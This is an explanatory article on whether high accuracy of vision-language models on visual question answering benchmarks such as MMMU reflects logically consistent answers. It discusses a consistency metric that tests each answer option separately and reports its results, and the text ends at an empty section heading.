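# Does high accuracy on visual question answering show logically consistent reasoning?

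## Visual question answering scores and logical consistency

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering questions about an image. Researchers use it to test vision-language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which take images and text as input and produce text. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of individual questions that a model answers correctly. On some of the best-known tests, models are now about as accurate as human experts, and many people take such scores as a sign that the models understand what the images show.

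A person who understands a picture can normally answer differently worded questions about it without self-contradiction. A high score does not show that a model can do the same, because accuracy only counts single right answers. A model can get many of these while contradicting itself on related questions that the test leaves out.

### A worked example

Suppose a photograph shows a bowl with exactly three oranges in it, all visible. A model receives the photograph and the question "How many oranges are in the bowl?", with the options (A) two, (B) three, (C) four and (D) five. It correctly picks B and earns full marks.

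A tester then asks about the same photograph in four new conversations, so that the model has no record of its earlier answers. Are there exactly two oranges in the bowl? Exactly three? Exactly four? Exactly five? The right answers are no, yes, no, no. Other sets of answers go wrong in different ways:

- No, yes, yes, no. A bowl cannot hold exactly three and exactly four oranges, so these answers contradict each other even before anyone compares them with the choice of B.
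- No, no, yes, no. These answers fit together, since they describe a bowl of four oranges. They contradict B.
- No, no, no, no. All four could be true of a bowl with six oranges. They still contradict B, because B means three.

The tester can also negate the question by asking, "Is it false that there are exactly three oranges in the bowl?" A "yes" contradicts both B and a "yes" to "Exactly three?"

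Finally, the tester shows a second photograph of the same bowl, now with four oranges, and repeats the original question. If the model picks "three" again, it is wrong, and its first answer may have depended little on the picture. The two answers do not contradict each other, though, because they are about different photographs, and the bowl could hold three oranges in both. The model contradicts itself only if it also accepts that the photographs show different numbers of oranges. Benchmarks of paired images, such as *NaturalBench* (2024), therefore measure joint accuracy, which is the share of sets of related questions in which every answer is correct. Logical consistency is a weaker property. It requires only that the answers to related questions about the same content can all be true together, whether or not they are correct.

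### How a model arrives at an answer

A vision-language model converts the image into numerical units called visual tokens and places them in one sequence with the text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a probability for every possible next token from that sequence. The software picks the most probable token or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities, then adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Researchers with access to these probabilities can see the probability of each of the letters A to D, or of "yes" and "no".

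Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, set out how the two cases differ. ("MLLM", for multimodal large language model, is another name for a vision-language model.) For the bowl of oranges, the two quantities are:

- P(B | image, question, options A to D), when the model chooses from the full list;
- P(yes | image, question, option B), when the model judges "three" by itself.

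The inputs to the right of the bar are different, so the model runs two separate calculations, and nothing forces the results to agree. In the multiple-choice case, the probabilities of the four options must also add up to one. If the model gives B ("three") a probability of 0.30 and the other three letters a little over 0.23 each, it chooses B. When the tester asks about "three" alone, "yes" needs a probability above one half. A model that only slightly favours the right option may therefore choose it from the list but reject it, along with every other option, when the tester asks about them one at a time. The model can also accept more than one option, with a probability of "yes" of 0.6 for "three" and 0.7 for "four", because the four probabilities of "yes" do not have to add up to one.

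Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. That text becomes part of the model's input, so the probability of the final answer depends on it. A differently worded question can lead to a different chain of reasoning, which is another way two answers about the same image can diverge.

### Question formats and how testers score them

Question formats include open-ended questions, which the model answers in its own words; multiple-choice questions, where it chooses from a list of options; and yes/no questions, where it accepts or rejects one statement.

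Scoring an open-ended answer takes some interpretation, since "3", "three" and "there are three of them" all have to count as right. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed rules to extract numbers and concluding phrases from a long response and compare them with the reference answer. An open-ended response with no valid answer counts as wrong. For a multiple-choice question, the software uses the same rules to find the chosen option and, if it finds none, picks one at random as the model's answer.

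Guessing scores almost nothing on most open-ended questions, about 25% on questions with four options and 50% on yes/no questions. Yes/no scores are also sensitive to response bias, a tendency to give a certain answer whatever the content. If a tester splits each four-option question into four yes/no questions, as with the oranges, a model that always answers "no" scores 75% because it rejects the three wrong options, even though it also rejects the correct one.

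A language prior is a different kind of shortcut, an expectation about the answer that comes from the wording of the question or from general knowledge rather than from the image. For example, a model can answer "orange" when asked what colour the oranges are, even without a picture. An image-free test runs a visual benchmark with the images removed to measure how many questions a model can answer this way.

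### Logical relations between questions

Whether two answers contradict each other depends on how the questions are related. Four relations cover most of the tests in this field.

| Relation | Example | Answers that cannot both be true |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence: both statements are true, or neither is | "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" and "Is the plate to the right of the cup?" | yes and no; no and yes |
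| Negation: exactly one statement is true | "Is the door open?" and "Is it false that the door is open?" | yes and yes; no and no |
| Mutual exclusion: at most one statement is true | "Are there exactly three oranges?" and "Are there exactly four oranges?" | yes and yes |
| Entailment: if the first statement is true, so is the second | "Is there a dalmatian on the sofa?" and "Is there a dog on the sofa?" | yes and no |

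If an image contains a dalmatian, it contains a dog, but the reverse doesn't follow. A model that answers "no" when asked whether there is a dog must therefore also answer "no" about a dalmatian to be consistent, but if it answers "yes" about the dog, it can consistently give either answer about the dalmatian.

The relations differ in how easily they expose a model that is not really using the image. A model that answers yes or no at random will contradict itself on half of all equivalent or negated pairs, but on only a quarter of pairs that involve exclusion or entailment. A model that always answers "yes" fails every negated and every mutually exclusive pair and passes all the others, while one that always answers "no" fails only the negated pairs. A contradiction rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which relation the experimenters used, and a low rate on equivalent questions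 alone could come from a model that gives the same answer to everything.

If a multiple-choice question has exactly one right option, a model asked about each option separately should say "yes" to exactly one. Gu and colleagues assume that there is exactly one, which is safe for counts of oranges but less safe for questions like the sample in Vals AI's *MMMU Pro*, a results page from an independent testing company. That question asks which of four developments "best explains" a trend in an image, and the options include the spread of pathogens across the Silk Road and invasions by Mongol tribes. Both could explain part of a trend, though only one can explain it best. If the yes/no version drops the word "best", a model could accept two options without contradicting itself, and a tester who counted this as inconsistency would be measuring a flaw in the rewording. Vague terms cause a similar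 problem, because a bowl can be "full" by one standard and not by another.

### Correct answers, consistent answers and sound explanations

Discussions of model "reasoning" often conflate three properties that can occur separately. An answer is correct if it is true of the image. A set of answers is consistent if they can all be true together. A written explanation agrees with the final answer if the answer follows from the explanation.

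Suppose the model writes that it can see two oranges at the front of the bowl and two behind, and then picks "three", which is correct but does not follow from its explanation. Standard scoring does not detect this mismatch, because the rules that Yue and colleagues wrote extract the final answer and ignore the intermediate steps. A model may also miscount, explain the wrong count clearly and answer accordingly, so that its explanation and answer agree but are both wrong. Agreement within one response also does not show that the model will give a compatible answer to the next question, since each new conversation starts afresh.

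Correctness and consistency have a firmer connection. If two answers are both correct, both are true of the same image, and statements that are true of the same image can obviously be true together. Two correct answers therefore never contradict each other, and every contradiction contains at least one error. ("Correct" has to mean true of the image here, and not merely a match with the answer key, which may itself contain mistakes. When Yue and colleagues had experts examine 150 answers marked wrong for the model GPT-4V, they traced 2% of them to errors in the benchmark's own annotation.)

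Logically consistent answers are not necessarily accurate. A model that miscounts three oranges as four may answer "four" to the open-ended question, "yes" to "Exactly four?", "no" to "Exactly three?" and "yes" to "More than three?" These answers are consistent with one another, but all four are wrong. A contradiction, however, proves that at least one answer is wrong, even when nobody knows the right one.

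High accuracy limits contradictions if it holds in every question format being compared. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly in one format and 90% of the matching questions correctly in another can contradict itself on at most 20% of the pairs, because each contradiction includes at least one wrong answer. A score in one format sets no such limit, since accuracy on the matching questions could be anything.

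### MMMU and the scores of current models

MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning) is among the most widely cited VQA benchmarks. Its 11,550 questions come from college exams, quizzes and textbooks and cover 30 subjects in six disciplines, from art and business to medicine and engineering. The images include charts, maps, sheet music, medical scans and chemical structures. About 94% of the questions are multiple-choice and 6% are open-ended. About 50 students collected the questions, and its developers then removed duplicates and discarded roughly a tenth as too easy.

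Yue and colleagues designed the benchmark to track progress towards "Expert AGI" by testing perception, knowledge and reasoning together. They use the term for an AI system that matches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a broad range of tasks. They argued that a strong score should be necessary for such a system but would not be sufficient. For comparison, they recruited 90 college seniors, three per subject, who could consult textbooks but not search the internet. On a 900-question subset, the weakest group of seniors scored 76.2%, the middle group 82.6% and the best 88.6%. GPT-4V, the strongest model they tested in full, scored 55.7% on the main test set.

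Models have since closed that gap. On the original MMMU, the highest developer-reported score listed by the score-tracking site AI Stats in spring 2026 was 86%, for the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 Plus. By then most leading laboratories were reporting scores on MMMU-Pro, a harder version that, among other changes, has more answer options and leaves out questions that models can answer from the text alone. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* page listed a score of 83.6% for that model in May 2026, and in July OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 84.6% with tools.

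Vals AI got higher figures for the same two models, 88.27% and 88.84%, and ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.64%. Much of the difference probably comes from the format. Vals AI gave the models four options per question, while Google averages scores from a ten-option version and a version that presents the question through the image. Prompts and settings may also have differed. The gap of about five points is small next to the progress since 2023, but it shows that a score depends on the format as well as the model. Vals AI also notes that the leading models have slightly surpassed the best human experts, but this comparison is loose because the human figure comes from the original MMMU.

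Most of the newest models have no MMMU-Pro score. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, already omitted the test, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new releases because scores have levelled off near the top. Neither MMMU nor MMMU-Pro appears in the benchmark tables of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement from September, or in those on the November pages for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now report results on a chart-reading test called Chartography, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 73.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 72.5%. These models would probably do at least about as well on MMMU-Pro as their predecessors, which would put the top scores between the mid-80s and just above 90%, depending on the format.

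None of these figures directly measures consistency. MMMU presents each question once, in one format, and the removal of duplicates, though sensible in a test of broad knowledge, also removed most chances for a model to contradict itself. A high score on single questions does not logically imply that the model would answer related questions coherently, as the oranges show. The score could still be good evidence of coherence in practice, if whatever enables a model to pick the right option also enables it to reject the wrong ones and to handle a negated version of the question. Alternatively, there could be a dissociation between accuracy and consistency, meaning that one cannot infer either from the other. To find out which is the case, experimenters have to put the related questions to the models and compare the answers.

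## Three views of what a high score shows

Some researchers treat a high score on a broad, hard visual benchmark as good evidence that a model understands images, and attribute most contradictions in its answers to how testers ask the questions. Others hold that a model can be accurate without being consistent, or consistent without being accurate, so testers need to measure both. A third group doubts that either property shows visual understanding, because a model can give correct and consistent answers without using the image.

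### High scores as evidence of understanding

Few people argue at length that a high score shows understanding. The idea mostly appears in how people describe scores. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports Google's record on MMMU-Pro and explains the benchmark as "multimodal reasoning", as if the test and the ability were the same thing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this view but describes it accurately. It says that developers routinely use benchmark accuracy to showcase what their models can see, and that the field has assumed higher accuracy means greater visual understanding.

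Yue and colleagues come closer to an argument. They wrote that a strong MMMU score would demonstrate "expert-level understanding and reasoning capabilities". They also cautioned that a high score is not sufficient for Expert AGI, but that caution concerns what the exam leaves out, not the questions it includes. Universities use questions like these to judge people, and many of the questions require applying a technique such as the Fourier transform to what the image shows. The students who collected them favoured questions whose answers were not printed alongside, which made it less likely that models had memorised the answers. A model that does well across 30 subjects can hardly owe its score to luck or a single trick.

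Yue and colleagues also gave text-only models automatic captions of the images, or text that software had extracted from them. Neither helped much, so they concluded that the questions require interpreting image and text together more deeply. That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the captions came from an early vision-language model and may have left out details needed to answer the questions. Captions would also add little if the text-only models were already answering from the wording of the questions.

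### Competence and performance

If high scores show understanding, the contradictions need another explanation. One possible explanation comes from cognitive science, where researchers distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in linguistics in 1965. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim".

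Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers should also consider whether a machine fails because it lacks an ability or because something prevents it from showing that ability. He took his method from developmental psychology. Babies may drop their toys because they control their hands poorly, not because they know nothing about gravity. Psychologists therefore showed them puppet shows, and the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech taught sign language to a chimpanzee, but it still did not acquire the grammar.

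One of Firestone's examples resembles the case of the oranges. Some image classifiers confidently label certain meaningless patterns as everyday objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People would not normally describe the patterns that way, but when Firestone and a colleague made them choose from the classifier's labels, they agreed with it more often than chance. Someone who picks "crossword puzzle" over "bagel" and "starfish" can still deny that the image shows a crossword puzzle. In the same way, a model that picks "three" from four options and then answers "no" to "Exactly three?" may have treated the list as a request for the best fit. But if picking "three" only means that it fits better than two, four or five, the right choice is weaker evidence that the model has counted the oranges.

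Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extended the argument to language models and described three kinds of obstacle. First, a task may make demands unrelated to the ability being tested. Models that could complete analogies between strings of letters did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, but other researchers replied that the shuffled version also requires counting, which the models did poorly. Second, a model may be allowed too little computation before answering. One experimental model filled a gap in a sentence wrongly after a few internal steps and correctly after more. Third, mechanisms inside a network can interfere with each other. Memorised sums, for example, can spoil the results of a general method for addition that the network has also learned.

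All three have plausible counterparts in VQA. A negated question requires the model to handle the negation as well. A model that must answer yes or no immediately has no room for a chain of reasoning, and a bias towards "yes" can override information the model has extracted from the image.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing what text-only models have learned. To find out whether a model has learned that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are" and not "is", a tester can read off the probability the model gives each word as the next one, or ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Reading the probabilities generally gave better or similar results, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure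 on the question is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

Using the probability of "yes" instead of the printed answer does not avoid this problem, because Hu and Levy's question-based tests also used the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A closer equivalent for images would be to give the model the photograph and compare the probabilities it assigns to two sentences, "The bowl holds three oranges" and "The bowl holds four oranges".

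*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that passing a single test does not establish a capacity, just as failing one does not prove its absence. For Millière and Rathkopf, competence requires a general and flexible method. They give the example of a model that adds by looking up memorised sums, which would not be competent at addition because it could not handle new ones. By that standard, if a model answers a question correctly but fails when it is asked in another form, the failure counts against competence until someone identifies the obstacle and shows that removing it restores the correct answer.

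Firestone accepted that some failures are fundamental. His example was a group of image-recognition networks that performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, and none of the obstacles he considered could explain this. Other researchers had attributed the failure to the networks' design, in which information flows only forwards. That explanation may have been premature, because Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning.

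Defenders of the scores can also ask how consistently people would answer. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human competence, a bias the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions the habit of excusing slips in people while counting them against models. People miscount and misread questions too, so a fair comparison would put the same related questions to them, with no chance to look back at earlier answers. That would show whether models contradict themselves more than people do, but it would not make the contradictory answers more reliable.

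### Accuracy and consistency as separate properties

Researchers were pointing out contradictions well before the current models existed. Ray, Sikka and colleagues (2019), in *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, gave the example of a model that answers "red" when asked for a balloon's colour and "no" when asked whether the balloon is red. They took such answers as a reason to doubt how well models connect words with what an image shows. To measure the problem, they assembled sets of questions, with each set about a single visual fact. Software generated some sets, and people wrote others with questions that require common sense, such as whether the balloon is the same colour as tomato sauce. On the human-written sets, a standard model of the time answered 60% of the questions correctly but got every question right in only 26% of the sets.

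Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2023), in *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency*, wrote that contradictions in models' answers "cast doubt on their true reasoning capabilities". They argued that if reasoning consists of drawing out what follows from a statement, a model that accepts the statement but rejects its consequence has failed to reason. Some earlier researchers had called a pair of answers inconsistent only if the model got a reasoning question right and the simpler question behind it wrong. Tascon-Morales and colleagues separated inconsistency from ordinary mistakes by counting every case in which a model accepts a statement and rejects something that statement entails, whether or not the answers are correct.

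Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about more recent models in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*. In one of their examples, a model says that a batter has hit the ball and then, about the same image, that the ball is flying towards the batter. They infer from such answers that models rely on "spurious correlations rather than demonstrating genuine understanding", though a contradiction alone doesn't show what caused the error.

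Gu and colleagues connect the problem to the multiple-choice format, because a list of options may contain cues that have little to do with the image but help a model find the right answer. Asking about each option separately removes the list, and a model that has learned the matter "correctly and reliably", in their words, should still give compatible answers. They found that the consistency of open models lags far behind their accuracy, though they tested only fairly small ones. They also suggest using the consistency test on new tasks where nobody has worked out the right answers, since it needs no answer key.

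These researchers define consistency in different ways. Ray and colleagues use "perfect consistency" to mean joint accuracy, where every answer in a set must be right. Jing and colleagues count a pair of answers as consistent if both are right or both are wrong, even if the two wrong answers contradict each other. By that measure, some small models were fairly consistent but almost never right, so consistency can be high when accuracy is low, as well as the reverse.

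Consistency is worth measuring under any theory of understanding, because users phrase questions in their own way and usually don't know which wording would have produced the right answer. If the answer changes with the wording, accuracy on one official version of each question overstates how far users can rely on the model.

### Right and coherent answers without the image

Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six widely used benchmarks and tested leading models on them without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. They often described the missing image in detail and reasoned from that description, a behavior the researchers call a "mirage". Such an answer can be correct and completely coherent, and the explanation may not reveal that the model saw no image. Asadi and colleagues conclude that high accuracy "does *not* reliably indicate visual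 understanding", and that written reasoning cannot establish it either.

Asadi and colleagues hypothesize that the cause lies in how models are trained, though they did not examine the models' internal workings. A model receives an image and a question and learns to produce the right answer. A person would do this by looking at the image. But a model that has already learned from vast amounts of text can often work out the answer from the question alone, and training rewards the right answer either way.

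They studied coherence within single responses, not across related questions asked in separate conversations, but the argument applies there too. Suppose a model has a strong language prior that bowls in test questions hold three oranges. It picks "three", accepts "Exactly three?", rejects the other numbers and answers the negated question to match. If the bowl does hold three oranges, all its answers are correct and consistent, yet it may never have used the photograph. Only a second photograph, with a different number of oranges, would show whether it had.

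This is also a problem for Gu and colleagues, who assume that a model judging one option at a time answers only from what it has learned about images and text together. Removing the other options removes one source of shortcuts, but the wording of the question can still provide others.

Asadi and colleagues write that they "do not claim that models never use images". A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one. A high image-free score therefore shows that models can do well on a benchmark without the images, but it doesn't show that they ignore the images when given them.

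### Where the evidence could decide

Someone can accept both the dissociation and the doubts about image use, but the three views lead to different expectations on six points.

| Point in dispute | Would support trust in the scores | Would support measuring consistency separately | Would support doubting both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether right answers survive a change of form | They usually survive | They often change although the content stays the same | They survive, but the model gives the same answers without the image |
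| Whether the drop exceeds what ordinary error predicts | Contradictions are no more common than the error rates in each format predict | Contradictions are more common than that | No direct bearing |
| Whether knowledge or its expression fails | Contradictions disappear when testers correct for response bias or allow more reasoning | Contradictions remain after such changes | The knowledge that emerges does not depend on the image |
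| Whether the model uses the image | Accuracy collapses without the image, and answers follow changes in it | Answers follow changes in the image in one format but not in another | Accuracy stays high without the image, and answers ignore changes in it |
| Whether consistency itself shows understanding | Consistency tracks accuracy so closely that it adds little | Consistent answers are usually right and depend on the image, even among models with equal accuracy | Consistent answers are often wrong, or stay the same without the image |
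| Whether the gap closes with better models | Contradictions become rare as accuracy rises | Contradictions remain common as accuracy rises | The gap closes, but image-free accuracy rises too |

Any model that makes mistakes will fail many sets of questions. The human-written sets that Ray and colleagues used averaged about 3.5 questions per image. If a model with 60% accuracy made its mistakes independently, it would get every answer right in about 17% of such sets (0.6 to the power of 3.5), or somewhat more because the sets varied in size. The actual figure was 26%, so the fall from 60% is not by itself evidence of anything beyond ordinary error. A critic could reply that mistakes about a single visual fact should not be independent, because answers that came from one stable reading of the picture would tend to be right or wrong together. To settle this, researchers have to count contradictions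 as well as sets that contain a mistake.

A shrinking gap would also need careful interpretation, because contradictions have to become rare as accuracy in every format approaches 100%. Users would benefit from fewer contradictions whatever the cause. But Asadi and colleagues warn that better language skills can hide weaknesses in vision, so a new model could be more accurate and more consistent than its predecessor while depending less on the image.

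## Testing each answer option separately

In May 2026, Gu and colleagues ran the option-by-option test from the oranges example on existing benchmarks. Their score, the Vision-Language Logical Consistency Metric (VL-LCM), combines a model's choice from the list with its yes/no answers about each option.

### Sufficient and necessary conditions

Gu and colleagues describe accepting the right option, three oranges, as a test of a sufficient condition, and rejecting two, four and five as a test of a necessary one. A model that gives the same answer for every option, whether "yes" or "no", passes only one of the two tests.

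In ordinary logic, a sufficient condition guarantees a result, and a necessary condition is one that the result cannot do without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a locked door. If people can open the door without force only by using the key, then using the key is necessary for opening it without force. The terms fit the option test in this ordinary sense if the condition is that the tester asks about "three", the result is that "yes" is the right answer, and exactly one option is right. Asking about "three" is then sufficient for "yes" to be right, and it is also necessary because "yes" is wrong for every other option.

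It matches less well in the general version of the theory, where Gu and colleagues write that the model should not give this answer without this image. Another photograph may show three oranges, so the answer "three" does not require this one. The rule holds only when a tester chooses a second image with a different answer.

They also describe the two conditions in terms of cause and effect, citing a later paper, *Are Necessary and Sufficient Conditions Converse Relations?* (2009), in which Gilberto Gomes stressed the difference between conditionals about sufficient causes and conditionals about necessary causes. But the option test doesn't involve causes. If three is the right number, one can infer that four is wrong, though nothing has caused it to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates grounds for inferring something from explanations of it, and the formulas need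 only the inference.

### How the score works

The calculation has five steps. The letter k stands for any one of the options.

1. P_MC(k) is the probability that the model picks option k from the full list.
2. P_YN(k) is the probability that it says "yes" when the tester asks about option k alone.
3. P_nec(k) is 1 minus the highest P_YN among the *other* options. It is high only if the model rejects all of them.
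4. The joint yes/no score is P_JYN(k) = √(P_YN(k) × P_nec(k)). This is a geometric mean, which falls to zero if either number is zero.
5. VL-LCM is the highest value of √(P_MC(k) × P_JYN(k)) for any option k.

Suppose a model sees the bowl of three oranges and gives the probabilities in the first two rows below.

| | Three | Four | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks it from the list (P_MC) | .70 | .20 | .05 | .05 |
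| Says "yes" to it alone (P_YN) | .80 | .75 | .30 | .10 |
| Rejects the others (P_nec) | .25 | .20 | .20 | .20 |
| Joint yes/no score (P_JYN) | .45 | .39 | .24 | .14 |
| Combined with P_MC | .56 | .28 | .11 | .08 |

The model correctly picks "three" and also accepts "three" when that option is tested separately. But it also accepts "four", with a probability of .75, which lowers the joint score for "three" to .45. VL-LCM is the highest number in the last row, .56. If the model had given "four" a probability of .10, the joint score would have been .75 and VL-LCM .72.

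Only the most tempting wrong option affects the score, so a model that accepts one wrong option can score as badly as a model that accepts three. The last step takes the highest value regardless of which option it belongs to, so the score can be computed without knowing which option is right.

Where an answer key exists, Gu and colleagues also report a joint yes/no accuracy, which counts a question as passed if the right option's joint score is above .5. This cut-off is lenient, because a model that accepts the right option with a probability of .95 and a wrong one with .70 gets √(.95 × .30), or .53, and passes despite the contradiction. A model that gives the right option a probability above .5 and every wrong option one below .5 always passes, since both numbers under the square root are then above .5. The joint accuracies below are therefore upper limits on the share of questions for which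 a model accepted only the right option.

### Results on MMMU

The study covers eleven models with openly available weights and between 7 and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They are four successive versions of InternVL, four of Qwen-VL, two versions of LLaVA, and Google's Gemma 3.

For MMMU, the researchers used the validation set because the answers to the main test set are not public. Their percentages are consistent with a total of 847 questions, which is about the number of multiple-choice questions among the 900 in the validation set.

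| Model | Accuracy (%) | Joint yes/no accuracy (%) | VL-LCM | Right choices contradicted, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 57.7 | 26.5 | .34 | 54 |
| InternVL-3.0-8B | 55.4 | 12.5 | .13 | 77 |
| Qwen3.0-VL-8B | 54.9 | 22.9 | .40 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.1 | 14.5 | .18 | 73 |
| Qwen2.0-VL-7B | 52.5 | 11.5 | .13 | 78 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 51.4 | 10.6 | .12 | 79 |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 50.7 | 18.0 | .18 | 65 |
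| InternVL-2.0-8B | 45.5 | 15.7 | .16 | 65 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 38.3 | 8.4 | .09 | 78 |
| Qwen-VL-7B-Chat | 37.9 | 3.5 | .03 | 91 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 37.1 | 16.1 | .21 | 57 |

The last column follows from the first two. InternVL-3.5 chose the right option on 57.7% of the questions but passed the joint test on only 26.5%. Even if it chose correctly on every question where it passed, it must have picked the right option and then either rejected it or accepted a wrong one on at least 31.2% of the questions. That is 54% of its right choices, and the other models did worse. So if each question has exactly one right option, every model's separate judgments contradicted most of its right answers.

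Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses. A model that could answer 16% of the questions without guessing, and picked at random among four options on the rest, would score about 37%. LLaVA-1.6 has an accuracy of 37.1% and a joint accuracy of 16.1%, so guessing could explain the whole gap. Guessing can't explain the whole gap for the stronger models. By the same rough estimate, InternVL-3.5 could answer about 44% of the questions without guessing and InternVL-3.0 about 40%, far above their joint accuracies of 26.5% and 12.5%. Part of the remaining gap is ordinary error, since a model has to get four separate answers right to pass.

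The models also rank differently on joint accuracy. LLaVA-1.6 is last on accuracy but fourth on joint accuracy, ahead of InternVL-3.0, which is second on accuracy. Across the eleven models, accuracy and VL-LCM have a correlation of .54 (1 means they rise together perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated). This figure is very uncertain because there are so few models. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −.1 to .86, which includes both no relation and a strong one.

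Joint accuracy was lower than accuracy for all eleven models in each of MMMU's six disciplines. For six of them, the ratio of joint accuracy to accuracy was lowest in technology and engineering. Gemma 3 chose the right option on 43.8% of the questions there and passed the joint test on 2.1%, compared with 71.4% and 21.0% in the humanities and social sciences.

### Results on ConBench and NegBench

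ConBench is a benchmark that asks about the same fact in several formats. Gu and colleagues themselves split 1,009 of its multiple-choice questions into yes/no questions. Qwen3.0-VL had the highest accuracy, 76.5%, but its joint accuracy was only 21.4%. Gemma 3 came seventh on accuracy, with 70.8%, and first on joint accuracy, with 46.2%.

Gemma 3 had ranked ninth in joint accuracy on MMMU. Between InternVL 3.0 and 3.5, joint accuracy rose from 12.5% to 26.5% on MMMU but fell from 44.2% to 18.8% on ConBench, although accuracy rose on both. These results make it hard to treat consistency as a stable trait of a model. It may depend on the subject matter, or on how a particular model reacts to a particular yes/no prompt.

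NegBench gives cleaner evidence. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to test whether models understand words such as "no" and "not". Each multiple-choice question offers four descriptions of an image, which say that something is there, that something else is missing, or both. For one photograph, the right description is that there is a person but no fork. The wrong ones are that there is a fork but no person, that there is a fork, and that there is no person. All three are plainly false, so accepting any of them is a clear error.

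Gu and colleagues used 5,914 of these questions with images from COCO and 5,032 with images from VOC2007, two older collections of everyday photographs. InternVL-3.0 was the most accurate model on both:

- On COCO, its accuracy was 93.2%, its joint accuracy 54.1% and its VL-LCM .56.
- On VOC2007, its accuracy was 95.4%, its joint accuracy 70.3% and its VL-LCM .69.

It must therefore have contradicted at least 42% of its right choices on COCO and 26% on VOC2007. These are the study's most convincing numbers, because such high accuracy leaves little room for lucky guesses. Negation may still explain some of the contradictions. To reject the description "No person is present in this image", a model has to answer "no" to a sentence that already contains a "no".

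Some models had a higher joint accuracy than multiple-choice accuracy. Qwen-VL-7B-Chat had an accuracy of 23.7% on VOC2007, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but a joint accuracy of 61.6%. Giving every option the same probability can never produce a joint accuracy above 50%, so the model must have distinguished many of the right descriptions from the wrong ones. It apparently could not show this when it had to pick from a list. Multiple-choice accuracy can thus understate as well as overstate what a model has extracted from an image.

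Accuracy and VL-LCM were also much more strongly correlated on NegBench, at .83 on COCO and .92 on VOC2007. On ConBench the correlation was .55, close to that for MMMU. How well accuracy predicts consistency seems to depend on the questions.

The researchers describe the 93% on COCO as a great jump from an earlier 54%. This comparison makes the newer models' improvement look a little larger than it is, because the 54% comes from CLIP, which matches images with captions and does not generate text. CLIP scored 39% before Alhamoud and colleagues trained it further on captions with negations, and 54% afterward. In the same work, LLaVA, which does generate text, already did much better than the CLIP models.

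### Two images and two statements

Gu and colleagues also adapted VL-LCM to NaturalBench, where each item combines two similar images with two questions whose answers differ between the images. They added four two-way choices to the original questions, in which the model picks one of two statements for each image and one of the two images for each statement.

The first image could match either statement 1 or statement 2, so the calculation covers both possibilities. If statement 1 is the match, the result is the fourth root of the product of four probabilities: that the model chooses statement 1, that it doesn't choose statement 2, that it says "yes" to statement 1 alone and that it says "no" to statement 2 alone. The calculation for statement 2 works the same way, and the higher result is the score for that image. VL-LCM for the whole item is the average over the four choices.

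InternVL-3.0 answered 79.8% of individual NaturalBench questions correctly, with a joint accuracy of 62.9% and a VL-LCM of .48. A joint pass on NaturalBench depends on only two yes/no answers, so these figures are not comparable with those from four-option questions.

The researchers then built a similar benchmark, NatConBench, from ConBench. Software drew two ConBench questions at random from the same category, each with its own image, and paired each question with both images, so that each statement should be true of one image and false of the other. NatConBench has 1,850 samples in 19 categories, half true/false and half multiple-choice. Gemma 3 had the highest VL-LCM, .60, with an accuracy of 81.0%. It scored much higher on perception questions (.78) than on those that need reasoning (.48) or knowledge (.54).

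For the true/false half, the software kept a pair if the images and questions differed and both original answers were "yes". This rule doesn't check that the first statement is false of the second image. For example, two street scenes could both contain a bicycle, and a model that correctly said the second one did would lose marks.

Choosing between images also requires the model to compare two images at once, which a yes/no question does not. In one published example, Qwen3.0-VL answered all four yes/no questions correctly and chose the right statement for each image. But when it had to choose the right image for each statement, it gave the wrong image the higher score both times. These answers are inconsistent, but the cause may be difficulty with handling two images at once rather than misunderstanding either one.

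### Accepting none, one or several options

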